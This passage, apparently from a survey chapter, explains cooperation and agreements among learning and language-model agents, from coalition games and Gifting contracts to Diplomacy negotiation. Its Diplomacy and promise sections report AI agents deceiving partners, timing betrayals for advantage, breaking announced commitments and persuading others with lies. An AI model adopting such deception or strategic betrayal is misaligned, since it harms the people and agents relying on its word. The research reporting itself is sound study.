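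A veto protected the weaker party, but it also left the group without an agreement in most games. To find out why, Ali studied 60 more games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In one game, the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42. The second party asked for a plan that would pay 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer instead offered one that would pay 77, 33 and 71. The second party vetoed it, and all three parties got their fallback payoffs.

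In all 60 games, the party that stood to lose had asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but such a plan passed in only six. When the proposer also saw how many parties would gain from each plan, one passed in 31 games. Without this count, proposers had been choosing plans that could not pass. A conflict of interest cannot explain the extra agreements, because the payoffs were the same.

### Groups chosen by their members

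Players sometimes form several groups at once. A hedonic game models this situation by assuming that each player cares only about who else is in its own group. *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (2025) gives the standard definition of an outcome as a partition, which places every player in exactly one group. A partition is Nash-stable if no player would rather move to another group or be alone.

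Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable partition. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, describe a strong agent that earns 0.85 alone and a weak one that earns 0.25 alone, but each would earn about 0.32 if they teamed up. The weak agent therefore wants to join the strong one, which would then want to leave. Nash stability does not require a group's consent to a newcomer, so the weak agent can keep following the strong one.

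Guo, Wu and Yiu tested whether language models settle into stable groups. Six agents formed groups to answer questions requiring mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents were based on each of the 2024 models GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each round, the agents said whether they wanted to move, and one of them could. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The study ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods.

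With a standard prompt, 41.8% of the episodes ended in a partition that the researchers counted as stable. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share to 58.4%. A prompt called Coalition-of-Thought, which told the models to compare the members' skills, estimate how well each group would perform, consider coordination overhead and then choose, raised it to 73.2%. With this prompt, the share fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

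The meaning of these percentages depends on what a group is worth to its members. In the paper, a group S with |S| members has the value

v(S) = (average of the group's best score in each skill) − 0.15 × |S|^1.3,

and each member receives an equal share. The second term is the cost of coordination. Such costs are real, as Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, found with 11 language models. Two copies of a model that each had half the information for a task generally scored lower than one copy that had all of it, and the weakest models lost about half of their score.

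But the costs in the formula are so high that the agents should not form groups at all. The paper's worked example has three agents, with these scores:

| | Mathematics | Facts | Logic | Payoff alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

Agent 1 alone has an average score of 0.46, which leaves 0.31 after subtracting the cost of 0.15 for a group of one. If agents 1 and 2 form a pair, their best scores are 0.68, 0.65 and 0.40, an average of 0.58. Subtracting the cost of 0.37 for a group of two leaves 0.21, or 0.10 each. If all three agents form a group, they get 0.02 each. Guo, Wu and Yiu use the example to show that the pair is better than the full group, but they leave out the payoffs for working alone, which are about three times each agent's payoff in the pair.

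By the formula, each of the six agents in the experiment would earn at least 0.51 alone, while no group would give its members more than 0.20 each. The only Nash-stable partition therefore has every agent working alone. Yet the average group under the special prompt had 2.1 members. The gap between working alone and joining a group is at least 0.31, which is larger than the differences of 0.14 to 0.22 below which the paper estimates that the models' choices become close to random.

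The partitions could still count as stable because the researchers checked stability by asking the models whether they wanted to move, not by calculating their payoffs. The 73.2% therefore shows how often the models said they were content with their groups, not whether they could have gained by leaving. With the special prompt, the models gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, compared with 64% under the standard prompt. But this consistency can make a bad partition look stable, since an agent that makes the same mistake every time will never ask to move. Guo, Wu and Yiu note that a consistent preference for a worse group still contributes to stability.

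The formula could also misstate what the groups were worth. Accuracy on the questions was 0.81 with the special prompt and 0.72 with the standard one, with nothing subtracted for coordination. If coordination reduced the groups' value by much less than the formula subtracts, the models may have been right to stay together. Testing this would require comparing each agent's results in its group with its results alone.

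## The Gifting game: why learning agents fail to form alliances and how contracts help

The rules of the weighted voting games guarantee each partner its agreed share. Without that guarantee, an agent that helps a partner first may get nothing back. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in games with a fixed total payoff, where two players can both gain only at the expense of a third. Independent learners failed to form alliances, but agents that could sign contracts succeeded.

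### A social dilemma inside a zero-sum game

Two players in a zero-sum game have no reason to cooperate, but with three players, two can gain together by taking from the third. To find out whether this creates a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues fix the third player's policy. The other two face a two-player game in which their combined payoff can vary. If this two-player game is a social dilemma, the original game contains an alliance dilemma.

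Hughes and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 three-player zero-sum games and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of them. The percentage depends on how the games are generated, but alliance dilemmas are clearly not rare.

One example is Odd One Out, in which three players each choose between two actions. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player wins the whole reward of 1. If all three choose alike, each gets 1/3. Suppose the third player is stubborn and always chooses the same action. The other two, the would-be allies, can either match it or not:

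| | Second ally matches | Second ally does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **First ally matches** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **First ally does not match** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Matching is the cooperative action. If neither ally matches, the stubborn player is the odd one out and wins everything. Greed is 2/3 (1 − 1/3) and fear is zero.

Now suppose each ally matches with probability p. Both match with probability p², which earns them 2/3 between them. Exactly one matches with probability 2p(1 − p), and the pair then earns 1. Their expected total is

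(2/3)p² + 2p(1 − p) = 2p − (4/3)p².

This is largest at p = 3/4, where each ally earns 3/8, a little more than an equal three-way split.

Gradient learning leads away from this point. If one ally matches with probability x and the other with probability y, the first earns

xy/3 + (1 − x)y = y(1 − 2x/3).

As long as y is above zero, the first ally can raise its payoff by lowering x. The second ally has the same incentive to lower y. Both probabilities therefore fall towards zero, and so do both payoffs. The stubborn player ends up winning every game, although it is completely predictable and learns nothing.

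Odd One Out fails one of the four conditions for a social dilemma given earlier, 2R > T + S, because T + S is the whole reward and two allies can never earn more than that by always cooperating. They would do best by taking turns at being the odd one out, earning 1/2 each on average. But the ally that matches first has to trust the other to match next time.

### Gifting

Hughes and colleagues designed a game called Gifting as a toy model of economic competition. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The game ends when all the players have used up their own chips. Whoever has received the most chips wins a reward of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

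If everyone discards every chip, the three players tie at zero and get 1/3 each. If two players swap a single chip and discard the rest, they tie for first place and get 1/2 each, while the third gets nothing. But if one gives a chip and the other gives none back, the receiver wins alone. The payoffs for a single swap are therefore R = 1/2, P = 1/3, S = 0 and T = 1, so both greed and fear are present.

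A player with five chips can stop giving to a partner that does not reciprocate. But nobody can retaliate against the player who moves last, and a lead of one chip is enough to win. Independent learners soon stopped giving and discarded their chips, which led to three-way draws.

Hughes and colleagues then replaced one of the learners with a bot that copied gifts, so that a learner who gave it a chip got one back. A learner came to exchange chips with the bot, and the two reached a two-way draw. The learners could therefore sustain an alliance with a partner that already reciprocated, but they did not develop reciprocity among themselves.

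### Contracts that bind and contracts that punish

Hughes and colleagues tried two kinds of contract. In the first, an agent makes an offer that names a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents make matching offers, such as a swap of chips, the contract takes effect and the environment blocks all their other actions. Neither agent can then betray the other, so they only have to learn which offers to make. With these contracts, agents learned to exchange chips.

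The second kind of contract leaves agents free to break their promises, but an agent that has not taken the promised action after six steps receives a penalty of 1. This is enough to deter cheating, because cheating raises a player's reward by at most 1/2, from a two-way draw to an outright win.

The difficulty is that agents have to learn to keep promises before it pays to make them. Suppose that one swap decides the game and that each partner keeps its promise with probability k. If both keep it, each gets 1/2. If only one does, that agent gets 0, and the cheat also ends up with 0 because it wins 1 and pays 1. If both break it, each gets 1/3 − 1, or −2/3. The expected payoff from signing is then

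k²/2 − (2/3)(1 − k)².

This exceeds the 1/3 available without a contract only if k is above about 0.84. Agents that still act almost at random break too many promises, so they learn to avoid contracts and get no further practice at keeping them.

Hughes and colleagues solved this with a "trembling hand", game theory's term for a player that sometimes acts by mistake. During training, they made agents sign with probability 0.5, whatever the agents preferred. In the example above, an agent that has signed does better by keeping its promise, whatever its partner does. It gets 1/2 instead of 0 if the partner keeps its own promise, and 0 instead of −2/3 if the partner does not. Agents can therefore learn to keep promises first and then to sign willingly.

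The contracts do not increase the three players' total reward, which is always 1. Two partners who draw each gain 1/6 compared with a three-way draw, and the third player loses its 1/3. That player may have cheated no one and simply failed to find a partner.

### Contracts that move rewards

Contracts can benefit everyone in games where the total payoff varies. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), agents can agree on binding transfers of reward. These contracts leave agents free to choose any action but specify who must transfer reward to whom as a result.

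A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4 could make a lone defector transfer 1.5 to the cooperator, the amount used in the example from *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the same work. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector would earn 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation would therefore be the better choice whatever the other player does. Any transfer above 1 would work in this game, because greed (4 − 3) and fear (1 − 0) are both 1.

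In the basic scheme, one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. Haupt and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium under this scheme maximises the group's total reward if agents see the full state and have a wide enough range of contracts. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies remain best responses at every point in the game, which rules out empty threats.

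The result follows from the proposer's self-interest. The proposer has to leave the others at least what they would get by refusing, but it can keep the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player expects 1 without a contract, and the pair earns 6 by cooperating. A proposer can demand a further payment of 2, which leaves it with 5 and its co-player with 1. The outcome is efficient but very unequal. According to the 2022 paper, the guarantee can fail when several agents make proposals.

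Agents still have to find a good contract, and this gets harder as the range of contracts grows. To address this, Haupt and colleagues' training method, MOCA, has agents first learn to act under many contracts, and only then learn which ones to propose and accept. Like forced signing in Gifting, this gives them experience of contracts before they have to judge them. The method raised the group's reward in versions of Cleanup and Harvest, but the researchers had chosen the general form of the contract for each game, and the agents settled only its terms.

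The choice of contract form seems to matter a good deal. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, ran MOCA on a Prisoner's Dilemma without a contract form designed for the game, and the agents ended in mutual defection. They also object that designers often cannot change agents' rewards. In their own method, each agent announces an action and then decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If all commit, the environment carries out the plan; otherwise, each agent acts freely. Agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, but still defected whenever the commitment failed.

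Longer commitments also let agents take turns. In another of Zhu and colleagues' games, either player can gain 2 while the other loses 1, and any other combination of moves gives both nothing. No agreement about a single step benefits both players. When agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to alternate, which earns each an average of 0.5 per step.

### Choosing partners instead

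Agents can also protect themselves by choosing whom to deal with, which requires no enforcer. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) trained a population of independent Q-learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4. In every round, each agent saw what the others had done in their last game and picked a partner, who could not refuse.

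With random partners, the agents learned to defect. When they could choose, their behaviour went through four phases:

1. They had not yet learned to choose well, so a record of cooperation brought no benefit and nearly all of them defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at finding cooperators, and mostly exploited them. But cooperators also played more games, because others kept choosing them.
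3. After about 5,000 episodes, agents began to retaliate. Tit-for-tat spread and exploitation became less profitable.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played something close to tit-for-tat.

An agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector to the other agents, so it was less likely to attract a partner in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and earned the most during the third phase, but they relied on others to punish defectors.

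Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when such a mechanism can succeed. In their model, a partner's cooperation is worth b to an agent, and its own cooperation costs it c. Two players stay together if both cooperated, and otherwise the agent draws a new partner at random. Suppose an agent plays two rounds. Cooperating costs c in each of them, but cooperating in the first also lets the agent keep a partner that cooperated. Such a partner is more likely than a random one to cooperate again, and this raises the expected reward in the second round by b × Var, where Var is the variance of the cooperation rates in the population. The overall advantage of cooperating is therefore

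b × Var − 2c.

If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and keeping a partner brings no benefit. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/4, so with two rounds b must exceed eight times c. The payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4 correspond to b = 3 and c = 1, which is not enough. Russell and colleagues show that longer episodes relax the requirement. Agents that always stay with their partner, or always switch, end up defecting on average whatever the initial population.

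Letting agents identify their partners can make cooperation less common. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, repeated the experiment with 32 agents and a different learning method for selecting partners. When agents saw a partner's identity but only its last action, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Defectors could pick out the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and the difference from the runs without identities was no longer statistically significant.

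Being able to exclude defectors is also not enough. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents with a built-in tendency to cut ties with defectors still fell into mutual defection, because they could defect themselves. They also needed an initial inclination to cooperate.

Players in Gifting can choose whom to give chips to, but the learners still failed to cooperate. This is probably because each game starts afresh, so a player who wins by betrayal can't be punished later. In the experiments with partner selection, a defector's record carries over to later games. Contracts are therefore more useful for single, high-stakes deals, where there may be no later game to punish a cheat in.

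### Who would enforce the contracts?

In all the contract experiments above, the environment enforces agreements perfectly and at no cost. Agents acting for people or companies would need some other enforcer.

Courts might enforce such contracts. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the UK Law Commission concluded in 2021 that the existing law of England and Wales can support "smart legal contracts", though questions remain about how they form, how to interpret them and what remedies apply. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, note that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person that can be liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be. Even if the law did hold the agent responsible, a fine that its owner pays months later might not change how the agent behaves. The penalty in Gifting works because it enters the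 reward from which the agent learns.

Ciliberto and colleagues therefore propose to prevent breaches, much as the first kind of contract in Gifting does. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to money, documents and other tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

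In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and get a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires each hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. The Airlock also holds the agency's 300-euro fee. It pays the agency once its agent proves the job is complete, and returns the money to the family if the visa application fails or 30 days pass. This prevents either side from cheating by withholding the work or the payment.

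The parties no longer have to trust each other's agents, but they have to trust the Airlock's software and its model of what each tool does. They also have to write down what they want precisely enough for a machine to check. The Airlock would enforce a badly written contract as strictly as a good one, and it guarantees only what the contract states. Two agents could also use it to hold each other to an alliance against a third.

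Less formal contracts are easier to write but leave more to interpretation. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate their own contracts. A program enforced some of these contracts, while others relied on another language model to judge what the parties had meant.

Reputation could partly replace enforcement, as it does when agents choose their partners. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this requires persistent identities, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name.

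## Diplomacy: keeping and breaking agreements among seven players

In Gifting, learning agents formed alliances only when the environment enforced their contracts. In the board game Diplomacy, nothing enforces an agreement, yet players depend on one another. Seven players each control a country on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by capturing 18 of them (*Should I Trust You?*, 2025). Each turn, the players talk in private and then reveal their orders at the same time.

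All units are equally strong, so an army needs a second unit's support to drive another out of a province. That second unit may belong to another player, so players need help from their rivals. But a player who has promised support can instead attack the province that the partner's army has just left, and the partner finds out only after both have given their orders. Only one player can hold the 18 centres needed to win, so even good allies have a reason to turn on each other eventually.

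### How the agents negotiate

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that played the game without talking. Each agent has a policy network, which generates possible orders, and a value network, which estimates each player's probability of winning from a position. The networks learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning. To choose its orders, an agent samples many candidates from its policy network, simulates the next turn with likely orders for the other players, and picks the candidate with the best average chance of winning.

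The researchers then stopped the learning and added one of two negotiation protocols:

- **Mutual Proposal** allows only one kind of agreement, a peace lasting one turn. Neither partner may attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. Peace takes effect if both propose it.
- **Propose-Choose** allows detailed plans. Each agent can send every other player a proposal that lists all the orders both would give next turn. Each agent then picks one of the proposals that involve it, and two agents have an agreement if they pick the same one.

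An agent simulates the next turn with and without a peace agreement, and proposes the agreement if that gives it a higher chance of winning.

Propose-Choose is harder, because the agent needs a plan that its partner will also pick. There are at least 10²¹ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so the agent samples some plans and scores each with the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that favours balanced deals. The score is

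(d₁ − b₁)(d₂ − b₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the partners' chances of winning with the plan, and b₁ and b₂ are their chances without it. Suppose each partner has a chance of 0.14 without a plan. Plan X would raise these chances to 0.20 and 0.16, while plan Y would raise both to 0.18. The totals are equal, but X scores 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012 and Y scores 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, so the agent proposes Y.

A partner may also have a better offer from someone else, so the agents simulate deals between all pairs of players and raise b to what each player could get elsewhere. If the second partner could get 0.17 from a third player, it would have no reason to accept X.

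Kramár and colleagues first made all agreements binding and ran 10,000 games with each mix of negotiators and silent agents. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The two protocols also used different agreements, so the comparison does not show which protocol is better.

The advantage was largest when six negotiators faced one silent agent, with each negotiator winning 2.49 times as often as the silent agent. If the seven win rates add up to 100%, each negotiator won about 15.6% of games and the silent agent 6.3%. Seven equal players would win 14.3% each, so each negotiator gained just over one percentage point and the silent agent lost eight.

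### Agents that break their agreements

When agreements are not binding, honest negotiators are easy to exploit. Kramár and colleagues tested two simple kinds of agent that break agreements, called deviators. A Simple Deviator makes agreements and then chooses its orders as if it had made none. Even this helps it, because the agreement restricts only its partner. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the agreement, and breaks the agreement if other orders would give it a better chance of winning than any the agreement allows. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

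The researchers then gave the honest agents two possible defences. Binary Negotiators stop making agreements with a player who has broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make that player lose. For the rest of the game, they choose the orders that maximise their own chance of winning minus the breaker's. Suppose one set of orders gives both players a chance of 0.20, and another gives the Sanctioning Agent 0.18 and the breaker 0.10. The Sanctioning Agent picks the second, which lowers its own chance by 0.02 and the breaker's by 0.10.

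Refusing further agreements greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, though deviators could still win more often when few players used this defence. Retaliation worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Neither defence affects play among honest players, because only a broken agreement triggers it.

### Waiting for the right moment

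Conditional Deviators break agreements for even a slight gain, so they often face retaliation from early in the game. Kramár and colleagues also built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its agreements until the immediate gain from a betrayal is large and its partners' ability to retaliate is small. The researchers searched for the thresholds that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. The best ones gave these results:

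| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Retaliation therefore removed nearly all the benefit of betrayal. An advantage of 1.7% amounts to about one extra win in 480 games, and some of it may be due to chance because the researchers picked the best of several settings. The Learned Deviator has a high win rate after a betrayal, but it waits for a favourable position before betraying, so it might have won many of those games anyway.

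But the share of agreements kept makes the Learned Deviator look safer than it is. A long game contains many agreements, and breaking just one can decide the game. Until it breaks one, the Learned Deviator behaves exactly like an honest negotiator, so its partners cannot tell from its record whether it will betray them later. Kramár and colleagues note that human players sometimes use the same strategy.

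Retaliation also hurts the agent that carries it out. A Sanctioning Agent could sometimes do better by letting a betrayal pass, or by breaking agreements itself. The researchers conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, and that agents that kept learning might gradually become less cooperative. Playing several games against the same opponents could help, because a late betrayal in one game would then have consequences in the next.

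### CICERO and the dispute over its honesty

The agents above exchange formal proposals, but CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary language and played at a human level. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a separate planning system. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 analysis, *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, attributed CICERO's success mainly to better strategy rather than better communication.

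Meta's researchers described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this using game transcripts, and reports that CICERO planned deceptions, broke deals and betrayed allies who were no longer useful. CICERO also once explained an absence to a human player by mentioning a girlfriend.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as deception. CICERO based its messages on the moves it was planning, but if it later found a better move, it could break a promise that had matched its plan. To show that CICERO was deceptive and not just unreliable, a critic has to show that a message was false when CICERO sent it. The remark about a girlfriend meets that standard, but a broken promise alone does not, even if it harms an ally just as much as a lie would.

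### Promises by language models

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy and colleagues had several of them play France against six copies of a smaller model, and tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One language model identified the promises in France's messages, and another checked whether France's next orders kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2.

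The models broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support a partner's unit or join an attack, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay out of the way. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that most limited their freedom. A simpler explanation is that support is harder to carry out. In their benchmark games, 6% to 14% of orders were invalid, and support orders failed especially often. The checking model counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so it probably counted some mistakes as broken promises.

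Broken promises are easier to identify in games simpler than Diplomacy. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its move. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6% of cases.

Many of these departures harmed nobody. In one game, five players decide whether to go to a bar, which is worth 10 to each visitor if fewer than half go. If only one other player has announced a visit, a player that said it would stay home can gain 10 by going without hurting the other visitor. Models took such harmless gains 72.9% of the time, and gains at the group's expense 38.4% of the time. But the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises of their own.

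*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. It then saw everyone's moves and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. When all the agents in a group used the same model, Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, GPT's from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the highest rates, over 90% of the breaks were already in the agent's private plan. However, the prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

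The Diner's Dilemma shows why these rates are hard to interpret. Five diners split a bill equally. A cheap meal is worth 5 and costs 2, and an expensive one is worth 10 and costs 8. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner always gains 3.8 more by switching to the expensive meal, because the other four pay most of the extra cost.

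Whether agents cooperated by ordering cheap meals did not depend on whether they announced their orders truthfully. GPT agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and earned 2 each. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive meals, ordered cheap ones and earned 2.99 each. When Claude and GPT played together, they soon announced their expensive orders truthfully and trusted each other more, but still earned only 2.

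Mixed groups could also exploit one member. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while they earned 2.62 each. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced cheap meals, but the others then ordered expensive ones. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though Llama saw every broken announcement and could have immediately earned 3.8 more by ordering the expensive meal.

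Messages can help players cooperate even when nothing enforces them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models play ten-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. When each player could send one non-binding sentence before every move, mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Two of the models had mostly alternated between their two moves when they could not talk, so the messages may have helped mainly by making their play steadier, and the increase is not clear evidence of trust.

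### When betrayal is hard to detect

Kramár and colleagues' defences work under favourable conditions, where agreements are precise and every player's orders become public, so an agent always knows when a partner has broken an agreement. The threat of retaliation is weaker if an agent might not notice a breach.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4 shows by how much. A single defection gains 1. Suppose the co-player detects it with probability d and then defects forever. The defector loses 2 in every later round, which is worth 2γ/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the probability of another round. Cooperation is stable only if

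1 ≤ 2dγ/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ 1/(1 + 2d).

The threshold is one third, as before, if detection is certain, but it rises to two thirds if the co-player notices only one defection in four. A late betrayal is also hard to deter, because even a victim who detects it at once has little of the game left in which to retaliate.

A Sanctioning Agent playing Diplomacy against the language models would punish partners whose support orders had failed because of a mistake. A more forgiving agent would avoid this but could be easier to manipulate. In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues put one model in charge of Turkey, which all the other powers regarded as an enemy, and told it to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. Copies of one small model played all the other powers, so stronger models may be harder to persuade.

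*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied promises in a game where four players fight over 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal and sees only the territories they hold or border, their own actions, and actions taken against them. Players negotiate in private, and nothing enforces their agreements. Language-model agents kept 70.2% of their agreements and people kept 65.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

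The researchers then told one agent to deceive the others when necessary. Its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, though telling it to bargain harder instead raised the rate almost as much, to 30.9%. The instruction to deceive raised the share of its negotiations that contained a deceptive message from 21.1% to 83.0%, but lowered the share of agreements it kept only from 70.6% to 62.2%. Much of the deception therefore did not involve breaking an agreement. For example, a player can hide a goal that conflicts with its partner's and still do everything it promised. A defence that reacts only to broken agreements would not respond to this kind of deception.

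## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

The language models that played Diplomacy did not learn from winning or losing. Agents that do learn from their own rewards have tended to defect, but most of them began by acting at random. A language model is first trained on a large body of human text, then post-trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It might therefore keep cooperative habits that a randomly initialised network never had.

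Language models often cooperate before any training on these games. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which three older models cooperated at least as much as a typical person. Post-training may not be the cause. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models before and after post-training, with copies of each playing one another for 200 rounds. When the models could see the last forty rounds, the post-trained versions cooperated less on average in all six games with two possible moves. In a public-goods game with a high return on contributions, the cooperation rate was about 60% before post-training and 43% after its first stage. The versions without post-training hardly reacted to changes in that return, so their 60% may reflect insensitivity to the payoffs more than a disposition to cooperate.

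### How a game trains a language model

In a game, a language model's action is a piece of text, such as a message or a proposed division of some coins. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on games of ten rounds as follows:

1. Two copies of the model play several games with the same random draws, so that differences in the results come from what the players wrote.
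2. For each round of each game, the program adds up the player's rewards from that round onwards, with later rewards counting for less.
3. It subtracts the average of the same sum in the other games. The difference is the player's advantage in that round.
4. If the advantage is positive, training makes every word the player wrote in that round more likely. If it is negative, training makes them less likely.

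Suppose a player earns 30, 20, 20 and 10 from round five onwards in four games. Its advantage in the first game is 30 − (20 + 20 + 10)/3, or about 13.3, so training reinforces what the player wrote in round five of that game. The calculation does not include the co-player's reward, so this is independent learning even though both players are copies of one model.

### A return to greedy play

Piche and colleagues used three games. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models could not recall the game from their training data. In another, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, and each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player. The players submit their demands at the same time. If they ask for more than there is, the items are divided in proportion to the demands.

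Trust-and-Split adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins, and each privately draws rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1. Each sends a message and then makes a demand. Both do best in the long run by being honest about their hands and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. The rules of the three games lead to these average payoffs per round, if players in Trust-and-Split are honest about their hands:

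| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Both defect (P) | Lone cooperator (S) | Lone defector (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 25 | 52.5 |

All three are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but Trust-and-Split is a mild one. A player with the losing hand gains 5 points by demanding all the coins, and the other player loses 50. If the other player then defects forever, the greedy player loses an average of 22.5 points in every later round. In a game with no fixed end, the threat of permanent defection would sustain cooperation at any discount factor above about 0.18, and Piche and colleagues used 0.96.

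The models still became greedy. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (8 billion), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). In all three games, average rewards fell or rose to the level of mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above that level and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but then demanded all the coins.

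A predictable last round could explain some of this, but Piche and colleagues found the same behavior when they trained models on games of random length. Pretraining on human text made the models more cooperative at first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but ordinary reinforcement learning removed this tendency.

Rewarding each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs produced cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 each when they played together, but against greedy agents they earned 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

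### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. LOLA, which anticipates a co-player's next learning step, can produce such agents, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. They therefore used a less computationally demanding form of opponent shaping from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024).

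Advantage Alignment changes only the number that training attaches to each round. Let A_t be the agent's advantage in round t and B_t the co-player's. Ordinary training uses A_t alone. Advantage Alignment uses

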